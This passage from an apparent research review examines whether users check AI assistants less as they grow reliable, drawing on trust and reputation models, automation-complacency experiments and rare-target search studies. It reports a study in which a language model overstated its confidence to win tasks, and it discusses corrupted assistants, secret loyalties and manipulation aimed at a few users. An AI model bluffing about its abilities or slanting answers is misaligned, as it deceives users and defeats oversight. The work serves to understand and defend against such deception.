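Agarwal and colleagues add that players who adjust gradually, as AI models do in training, generally don't settle at the balance point, so their method changes the rewards as the two models change. On programming tests, this cut the hallucination rate by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. These hallucinations were plausible wrong answers rather than lies aimed at chosen users, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the training method than for audits as a defence against a determined manipulator.

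### Users who monitor less as trust grows

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure. In their model, users and developers meet repeatedly, and strategies that do well spread through each population. Some users always adopt a developer's system without checking it, and some never adopt. Others start by adopting and check every round, dropping a developer they find unsafe. A fourth group does the same until it has seen a set number of safe rounds, then checks only occasionally. A fifth instead checks less after a run of bad experiences. Developers supply either safe systems, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty.

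An example with invented figures shows how trust can undermine itself. Over ten rounds, a developer earns 4 per round from adoption, minus 1 for safety if its system is safe or a penalty of 0.5 if it is unsafe. If users check every round, a safe developer averages 3 per round, while an unsafe one loses its customers after the first round and averages only 0.35, so safe systems spread. Once nearly all systems are safe, checking takes effort but brings almost no benefit, so users who never check do better and become more common. With those users, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 per round and a safe one earns 3, so unsafe systems return.

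Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: developers offer unsafe systems that nobody adopts, people widely adopt unsafe systems, or people widely adopt safe ones. Safe systems are widely adopted when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and monitoring costs are low enough for users to check at least occasionally. Low monitoring costs help because users then lose little by checking occasionally. A user who requires three safe rounds before trusting a system, then has a 10% chance of checking each later round, incurs on average only 37% of the full monitoring cost over ten rounds.

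The developers in the model are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so the model explains how a whole market can drift towards carelessness better than it explains a planned betrayal. A developer that acted like Sobel's enemy would behave well for the first three rounds and badly afterwards. If the user then checked one round in ten, the user would catch it, on average, in its tenth unsafe round.

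### Lies that pass as mistakes

In Sobel's model, a friend never gives a false answer, so a single lie reveals an enemy. Real assistants make honest mistakes, so a dishonest assistant's lie can pass for one. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task. Users can do the task themselves, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try. A strategic agent collects the fee even if it fails. Users don't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is.

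Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version of the model. If users believed every report was honest, they would blame each failure on bad luck. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty, so it would have a reason to lie. An agent may sometimes gain by claiming too little confidence instead, because the user then keeps the task and never sees the agent fail.

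They also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report came from the incentive and not from poor self-knowledge. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's motives couldn't recover that part.

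In the experiment, bluffing did less damage when agents were more able. The loss fell from 562% of the possible gains when every agent had low ability to 36% when every agent had high ability. At 562%, users would have done far better without the bluffing agent. But the experiment concerns an agent that exaggerates to win work. A manipulator who wants users to believe a particular false answer may be able to do far more damage with a single success.

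Reliability also makes it harder for that manipulator to pass off a false answer as an ordinary mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has corrupted an assistant so that half its answers about a medicine are false, and then catches one false answer. If an uncorrupted assistant would be wrong 5% of the time, the chance of corruption rises to only 9%. If it would be wrong 0.1% of the time, the chance rises to 83%. As error rates fall, users become less likely to check answers, but any false answer they do find is much stronger evidence of corruption.

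### When reputation protects users

Unlike a pure enemy, an adviser who profits from being used has a reason to stay honest. In an example that Salonen and Wiberg adapt from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more efficient candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they don't, but there is only a one-in-three chance that they share the board's preferences. If the board were filling the post for only one term, it should choose the safe candidate.

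Over five terms, the board can expect a total of about 4.2 units from the risky candidate, compared with 2.5 from the safe one. A candidate with the wrong preferences gains 1 by following them but 2 by holding the post, and so behaves well for three terms, has an even chance of behaving well in the fourth, and misbehaves in the fifth. The board benefits from the good behavior even though it learns nothing about the candidate's motives during the first three terms.

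An AI provider with many subscribers is in a similar position, and has no fixed last term. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies how market forces can hold sellers to their promises. Suppose a provider would lose $5 billion of future business if the public learned that it had manipulated its users. Even at a 1% risk of exposure, a manipulation that earns less than $50 million isn't worth trying. Higher reliability can strengthen this protection by attracting more customers, which gives the provider more to lose.

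The risk of losing its reputation deters a provider less when it targets only a few people. If a provider slants an answer for 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing, there is a 95% chance that at least one will, compared with 1% if it slants the answer for one person. Reputation is therefore a much better defence against slanting everybody's shopping advice than against deceiving one finance officer. It also fails as a defence if a single lie is worth more to the provider than its whole business, or if the business is about to close.

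The person who gains from the lie may not be the one whose reputation suffers. An employee who builds a secret loyalty into the assistant risks a job and perhaps prosecution, but not the provider's $5 billion. An outside attacker can exploit trust that the provider took years to earn, and may lose nothing if a user notices. In these cases reputation deters manipulation only indirectly, by giving the provider a reason to keep such people out.

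Users can influence whether an adviser stays honest or exploits their trust through the size of the decisions they hand over. In the model of Atakan and colleagues, the person who may be biased is the one who receives the advice and makes the decisions, not the adviser. When the bias may be large, it is best to start with small decisions and move to bigger ones, because the prospect of bigger ones gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well now. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stake over as many decisions as possible. Neither measure protects the last and largest decision, in which a biased decision-maker always acts on the bias.

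Reputation also depends on somebody eventually finding out the truth, and some advice is never clearly shown to be right or wrong. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models a hostile sender whose messages could plausibly have come from an honest one if the facts were different. Receivers may still disagree about the facts after any number of messages. Letting them check facts doesn't limit this kind of deception, but the sender's concern for reputation can. When advice is slanted but contains no plainly false statement, a provider's fear of losing its reputation may therefore limit the slant more than a user's fact-checking, but only if the provider is the one who would gain from it.

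## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable automation

The user in Lijo's model stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort. Real people monitoring a machine may stop for other reasons, or may not stop at all. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s with simulated cockpits, control rooms and radar screens, where they can make the machine fail at set times and count how many people notice.

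### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer across two experiments. In the first, participants had to keep a drifting target centred in a window with a joystick, move fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and watch four temperature and pressure gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine did most of the gauge monitoring, and participants had to step in only when it missed a fault.

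*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault corrected itself, so someone who had overlooked it was never alerted to it.

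In this experiment, reliability means the share of faults that the routine caught. For half of the people it stayed constant, at either 14 faults in 16 (87.5%) or nine in 16 (56%). For the others it switched between those levels every ten minutes. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which puts the lower level at 52%, people caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later ten-minute block. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

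In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then caught nearly every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

### Steady reliability and high reliability

Among the people whose routine had constant reliability, those with the 87.5% version did not do significantly worse than those with the 56% version, so this experiment doesn't show that people stop checking reliable machines. Parasuraman and colleagues found this result "somewhat surprising". There were probably only about six people on each side of the comparison, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Whether reliability changed clearly did matter. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that repetition strengthens the view.

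The figures also give a rough escape rate, the share of all faults that neither the routine nor the person caught. If people caught a third of the routine's failures at both constant levels, about 8% of faults escaped with the better routine and 29% with the worse one. With the variable routine, which caught 72% of faults on average, only about 5% escaped. The variable routine therefore led to fewer escaped faults than the better constant one, even though it was less reliable, because people were more alert when using it. But on the same assumptions, a constant routine that caught more than about 92% of faults would have beaten the variable one, even if people still overlooked two-thirds of its failures.

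Other researchers did find an effect of reliability itself. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) summarise two of these studies in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. May and colleagues (1993) found that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found more complacency with highly reliable automation. In a companion study, they found that complacency was more likely when nobody had explained the automation's behaviour to its users.

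In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures about equally well at all three levels and spread their gaze fairly evenly across the displays. This is the largest monitoring experiment described so far, and it counts against a simple rule that people scrutinize automation less with each rise in reliability. However, everyone saw all three kinds of display together, so they may have formed a single impression of the whole set. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't adjust their attention to each source separately than evidence of how they would monitor a 95% reliable system on its own.

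In the same experiment, people overlooked the automation's failures about 2.5 times as often when it missed a real problem as when it raised a false alarm. Unlike a false alarm, a missed problem does not draw people's attention or prompt them to check.

### A single failure after a run of successes

A few researchers have tested automation that fails only once, which is closer to near-perfect reliability than a routine that misses two faults every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) did this in 30-minute sessions and found that people doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

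Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Reliability at levels they describe as realistic "severely impaired" monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, which is the most direct laboratory support for the first step of the argument. The work began as Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*. Its second experiment tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as people gained experience with them. People also monitored displays less well when they were harder to interpret, which Bailey counts among the strongest influences on monitoring.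 This finding is relevant to AI assistants because an answer about contract law, for example, is much harder to interpret than a gauge.

The automation in these studies failed by missing something, so people mostly risked errors of omission. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* also tested errors of commission. People diagnosed faults in a simulated plant with a decision aid that was right on several trials in a row. The aid then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell much more when the diagnosis was wrong.

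Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how people's history with an aid affects their response to a wrong diagnosis. They trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, and admitted to the experiment only those who then passed a test. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong one.

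| Student's earlier experience | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. The number of consecutive correct diagnoses had no significant effect, and among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Students without an early failure looked at 92% of the information they needed, compared with 97% for the others, and neither figure declined measurably during the two-hour session. Evidently, 20 correct diagnoses are not enough to make well-trained people check less when they have just been told to check everything.

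### The first failure

Some researchers believe that the first failure after a faultless run is especially dangerous, and that people cope much better with later ones. Results from the spacecraft simulation fit this "first-failure effect", but an older experiment with air traffic displays only partly supports it.

In Thackray and Touchstone (1989), *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of them had a computer aid that flagged 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one early in the session and one near the end. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two per student), and students without it caught 36 of 40 when shown the same two conflicts. This contradicted Thackray and Touchstone's expectation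 that people with the aid would depend on it and overlook what it missed.

The aid slowed people down on the early conflict, which took them 28 seconds on average, compared with 14 for people without it. By the end the times were 26 and 24 seconds, which is not a significant difference. The gap closed because people without the aid became slower as they tired, not because a first-failure effect wore off. Times with the aid hardly changed. Nobody missed the early conflict, and all nine misses came in the last half hour, split almost evenly between the groups.

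The null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Five of 20 people with the aid missed the late conflict, and four of 20 without it. With groups of that size, a study would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the miss rate from 20% to 40%. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the result may be due to their instructions, which told students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their job. Participants in the 1993 study were told that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on their other two tasks, though they were also told to supervise the automated routine. The radar students also had no flying or fuel management to distract them. Their result is therefore compatible with the later finding that people monitor well when monitoring is all they have to do.

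A first failure can make people more careful only if they find out about it. In the spacecraft simulation, an alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student who had accepted a false diagnosis soon knew. In the 1993 flight simulation, an overlooked fault vanished after ten seconds. The automated routine failed at least twice in every ten minutes, yet people whose routine had constant reliability kept missing most of the failures. A user is likewise likely to notice when code from an assistant crashes. But the user may never discover that a comparison of suppliers was slanted, and so would have no reason to be more careful next time.

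### Attention and trust

The usual explanation for these results is that attention is limited and people give it to the tasks that only they can do. Parasuraman and Manzey adopt this account in their review, and eye-tracking studies support it. Merritt and colleagues report that in Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) study of air traffic controllers, participants who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Bagheri and Jamieson found a similar result.

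Looking is not always enough, though. Two teams of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, and complacency persisted. In the spacecraft simulation, eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of them had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened every relevant display, so a log of their clicks would have recorded them as having checked properly. But four of the five could not correctly report what the displays showed, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only the fifth knew of the contradictory evidence, and that student accepted the diagnosis anyway.

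Studies in driving simulators have found similar results. People in automated cars respond quickly to something obvious, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing the road, but often don't react when the automation fails without a clear cue. They are also slower to take over when they are doing a second visual task.

How much people trust automation only partly predicts how closely they monitor it. Bailey found that people who reported more trust monitored less well. In the spacecraft simulation, however, students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while their checking stayed close to complete throughout. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems when busy. People's attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers, accounting for about 18% of the variation, but a general tendency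 to trust machines did not. These situations were hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. Still, asking users how much they trust an assistant looks like a poor way to find out how much they check it.

Some people may be more prone to lapses than others. MITRE (2021), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, describes a study of 40 undergraduates who did a similar set of tasks. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire missed more of the automation's failures. They were also worse at the manual tracking task, though they should have been better at it if they had been shifting their attention to the manual tasks. Complacency scores correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday absent-mindedness (0.71). General inattention therefore seems to explain these students' misses better than a choice to prioritise the manual tasks.

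Merritt and colleagues report that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is understandable, since people who practice with a reliable machine mostly see it work.

### Whether sparse checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone checked too little. Like the user in Lijo's model, a sensible person checks only as much as the failures warrant and so misses some. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often it was best to check and show that the person checked less often.

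In the 1993 flight simulation, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults the automated routine missed, as did people whose automation had constant reliability. Catching all of them would require a glance every ten seconds. With a routine that caught 87.5% of faults, that means 30 glances for each fault the routine missed. If the routine missed only one fault in 1,000, it would take 3,750 glances, each taking attention away from flying and fuel management. Few employers would want a pilot to do that unless a missed fault was very dangerous.

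However, the same experiment gives good reason to doubt that the inattentive group was making a sensible trade. If it had been, the more attentive group should have performed worse on its other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, even though people with the variable routine caught more than twice as many failures. They may have worked harder or become more tired, which these comparisons would not have detected, but the result suggests that the others could have looked more often without losing much.

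Later researchers responded to Moray and Inagaki by measuring checks as well as missed failures. In the spacecraft simulation, each diagnosis can be verified only with a known set of readings, so Reichenbach and colleagues could say exactly how far each student's check fell short. This avoids the circular reasoning of treating a missed failure as the only proof of complacency. It doesn't settle whether a complete check was worth making, because the standard came from the experimenters' instruction to check everything, not from weighing the benefits against the time and effort. The four students who opened every display without taking it in are harder to defend as rational, since they spent time on a check and gained nothing from it.

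Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more sweeping objection in 2004. They called complacency a "folk model", a familiar label that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. Blaming the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on a complacent crew, for example, describes the crew's failure to notice a fault but not its cause. The same objection applied to NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Nobody had measured the self-satisfaction, and the lack of vigilance was already known.

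The criticism weakens the experiments less, because they define complacency by behaviour and their definition yields predictions that can fail, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made a similar defence in 2008. Dekker and Hollnagel's warning still applies to anyone who calls users of AI assistants complacent merely because they accepted a wrong answer.

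A user who doesn't check will miss a false answer whether they are careless or sensible, so the distinction matters little to the argument about manipulation, but it matters more to the choice of remedy. A warning may help someone whose attention has drifted, but it gives no new reason to someone who has correctly judged that checking isn't worth the time.

### Replications and professional operators

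The largest synthesis since 2010, Onnasch and colleagues (2014), combined earlier experiments on a slightly different variable, the degree of automation, meaning how much of a job the machine does, from gathering information up to deciding and acting. As the degree of automation increased, people's workload fell and routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It suggests that an assistant that recommends a supplier may leave its user more exposed than one that only collects prices, even if both are equally reliable.

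Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have questioned whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory, where most participants are students who learned the task that week. They found no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement is unresolved, and it also bears on reliability, because a professional who has run a plant for years knows what the readings ought to be, unlike someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject.

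*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested whether a second aid can make up for lost attention. People in a simulated air traffic control task used a simpler aid alongside a more capable one. Having both could help when the capable aid failed and the simpler one stayed reliable, but it could do harm when both failed. A manipulator who corrupted a source shared by two AI assistants would cause both to fail.

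### Rarer failures, and failures that someone aims

Good assistants are already more reliable on easy questions than the automation in these experiments. Higher reliability is hard to study because the experiments would take too long. At 16 faults every ten minutes, a routine that missed one fault in 1,000 would fail about once in ten hours. Experimenters can schedule a single failure, but they can't give people the experience of a long record in an afternoon. Someone who has seen an aid make 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 14% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, that person would need to see about 3,000 correct diagnoses in a row, which would take 300 hours in the spacecraft simulation.

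Parasuraman and colleagues speculated that complacency would still limit performance when reliability was between 99% and 100%, but did not test this. Thackray and Touchstone thought such questions might require long field studies in which researchers introduced rare errors into real or highly realistic work. A person who uses an assistant every day for a year gains much longer experience with it than these laboratory studies could provide. If scrutiny keeps falling with experience, as Bailey found it did over three sessions, the laboratory figures understate the effect.

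The failures in these experiments were not targeted, either. In the 1993 flight simulation, the experimenters divided faults equally among the four gauges and made them occur at unpredictable intervals. A saboteur would have picked the gauge that people looked at least and waited until tracking was hardest, so detection could have fallen well below 33%. The saboteur would also have tried to alter the readings that revealed the fault. Participants in these experiments could always discover a failure by checking a gauge, a flow rate or a pair of altitudes, and the experimenters kept those readings accurate.

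## Studies of vigilance and of searching for rare targets

People who only had to watch the gauges in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly every failure, but people can miss briefer or less obvious signals even when finding them is their only task. Experiments show that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement) and, separately, that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer (the low-prevalence effect). As an assistant improves, its false answers become rarer but users don't keep watch for longer, so the argument about manipulation depends mainly on the low-prevalence effect.

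### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial in short, equal steps for two hours, and people had to respond whenever it made a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

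A 10% loss is small compared with the two-thirds of failures that people overlooked in the flight simulation when they had other tasks to do. It was also easy to reverse. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline Mackworth found, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect.

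### Why detection falls during a watch

Psychologists have proposed three main kinds of explanation. One is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. Another is that watching is so dull that the mind wanders. The third is that people still notice the signals but become less willing to report them. They expect too many signals at first, then learn how few there are and want stronger evidence before they respond. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported the third explanation.

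Researchers compare these explanations using signal detection theory, which separates two causes of a miss. *Sensitivity* is how well the observer can tell a target from everything else. The *criterion* is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a target. If only the criterion becomes stricter, misses rise and false alarms fall. If sensitivity drops, the observer confuses targets with other things more often, and any drop in false alarms is too small to make up for the extra misses.

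The evidence is mixed on whether people detect fewer targets over a watch because their sensitivity declines or because their criterion for reporting a target becomes stricter. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these tasks make almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion then lowers detections but can't lower false alarms any further, so it looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they had people watch for names of four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs, which provoked more false alarms. When they compared only the real targets with these lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer declined.

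Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research. A newer method compares how well people detect weak and strong signals early and late in a watch. Its first results showed lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, and more lapses, in which people don't respond at all. When other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. No single explanation covers every task, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that one ever will.

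### Rare targets in pictures

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

However, people missed far fewer tools overall when tools were rare. They overlooked a tool in 3.5% of all pictures at 50% prevalence and in 0.3% at 1% prevalence, because the number of tools fell fiftyfold while the miss rate rose only about fourfold. The models of checking produced the same pattern.

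Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags for 78 forbidden items, provides evidence on much rarer targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million of these searches. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports a detection rate of 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs's abstract for *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* adds that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered detection by a similar amount.

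In the game, the rarity of each particular item mattered, not only how often a bag contained something forbidden. If the same holds for text, a user who regularly catches an assistant's invented references could still be poor at spotting a slanted recommendation, because that error is different and much rarer. But the game data are less conclusive than an experiment, because the players had little practice with the rarest items and some of those items may have been harder to recognise.

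### What a stricter criterion does

A worked example shows how someone can miss many rare targets without becoming less attentive. Suppose an observer gets an impression of each picture that can be scored as a number. Pictures without a target score 0 on average and those with one score 3, and both kinds vary with a standard deviation of 1. The observer reports a target whenever the score exceeds the criterion. If p is the share of pictures with a target, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

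1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

| Pictures with a target | Best criterion | Targets missed | False alarms on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

The observer's sensitivity is the same in every row. In 1,000 pictures with ten targets, the strict criterion leads to about five misses and one false alarm. The old criterion would lead to only one miss but 66 false alarms. An observer who considers both mistakes equally bad therefore does best with the strict criterion, even though it misses half the targets. If a miss did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would return to 1.5.

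Real searchers show the same pattern. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found about 60% of targets at 50% prevalence but only about 40% at 10% prevalence, while their false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. These averages give a sensitivity of about 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower, so nearly all of the extra misses came from a shift in the criterion.

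*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made the criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The direction of this shift is well established, but its true size is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

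*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) describes separate thresholds for how much evidence identifies a target and how long to keep looking. After many pictures without a target, people require more evidence and also stop looking sooner. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested displays that people monitor continuously, with no separate pictures to give up on. People still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, so early quitting can't be the whole cause. For someone reading an AI assistant's answer, quitting early would mean skimming it, and requiring more evidence would mean noticing something odd but letting it pass.

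### Misses that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses happen because someone who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times presses it again just before realising that a target is there. They had 20 young adults search for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

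| Pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people in the second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets. They caught well over half of these mistakes without anyone telling them they had made one, and almost all their corrections (94%) fixed a miss. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Each group had only ten people, and each person saw just 20 targets in the low-prevalence condition, so the study could easily fail to show that an increase of this size was real.

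Other experiments suggest that slips are only part of the problem. Wolfe's team gave participants "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly, but the participants still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that monitoring one's own speed might be distracting. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used eye tracking and rapid sequences of images, and attributed misses to perception as well as hasty responses.

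Radiologists provide a stronger test, because they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and have time to correct a slip. Fleck and Mitroff cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that did find one. They took 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, and spread them over many months of a hospital's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, more than twice the share they missed when they read the same 100 scans together as a test. People may take more care over a test than over ordinary work, which could account for some of the difference, but hasty key presses are unlikely to explain the misses.

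### The role of feedback

Rarity may do less harm when people aren't told whether they were right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback after every display missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, did not miss reliably more targets at the lower prevalence and raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking targets. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger criterion shift in experiments with feedback on every trial.

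Their explanation is that when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A programmer gets similar feedback from an assistant whose code runs correctly day after day. A manager who reads an assistant's comparison of suppliers may get no feedback, and so might stay more suspicious than the laboratory results suggest. Unlike laboratory feedback, feedback from ordinary use can be misleading. Code with a hidden weakness also runs, so the programmer can count a manipulated answer as another success.

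### From pictures to an assistant's answers

The vigilance decrement probably has little effect on most users of AI assistants, because they ask questions when they want to and the answers stay on the screen. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from existing experiments that detection doesn't decline when signals remain visible. Someone who spends a whole shift approving an AI agent's actions as they scroll past is much more like one of Mackworth's observers.

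The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to checking AI output, since it occurs even when people can study a picture for as long as they like. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the effect to AI and argues that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This argument is based on studies of human inspectors, not on a test with AI users. False statements also differ in several ways from the tools people look for in pictures.

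One difference is that a false statement has no fixed appearance. Wolfe and colleagues describe searches in which people looked for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three broad categories, such as fruit. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones, even though the pictures were easy to recognise. False statements are a far broader category than fruit. A reader looking for a particular error may also overlook a different one. When researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, only four of 24 radiologists searching for small white nodules reported it, although most had looked at or near it.

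Unlike someone searching a picture, readers can also look things up. They should therefore be more willing to act on a doubt, since a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check a source. But they have to doubt an answer before they will check it. In the worked example, an observer with a criterion of 1.5 catches 93% of targets. If false answers looked exactly like true ones (zero sensitivity), the same observer would catch only 7% of the false answers and would also look up 7% of the true ones. Rarity therefore mostly makes crude falsehoods harder to catch, as the loss of scrutiny did in Lijo's model.

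In several vigilance experiments, people who started with frequent signals later detected more than people who started with rare ones, even when both groups then faced the same number. Someone whose first AI assistants often made mistakes might therefore stay more alert than someone who has only used reliable ones.

A second reader can catch some of what the first missed. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, a 2026 field experiment, warns that people who see equally few targets tend to make the same mistakes.

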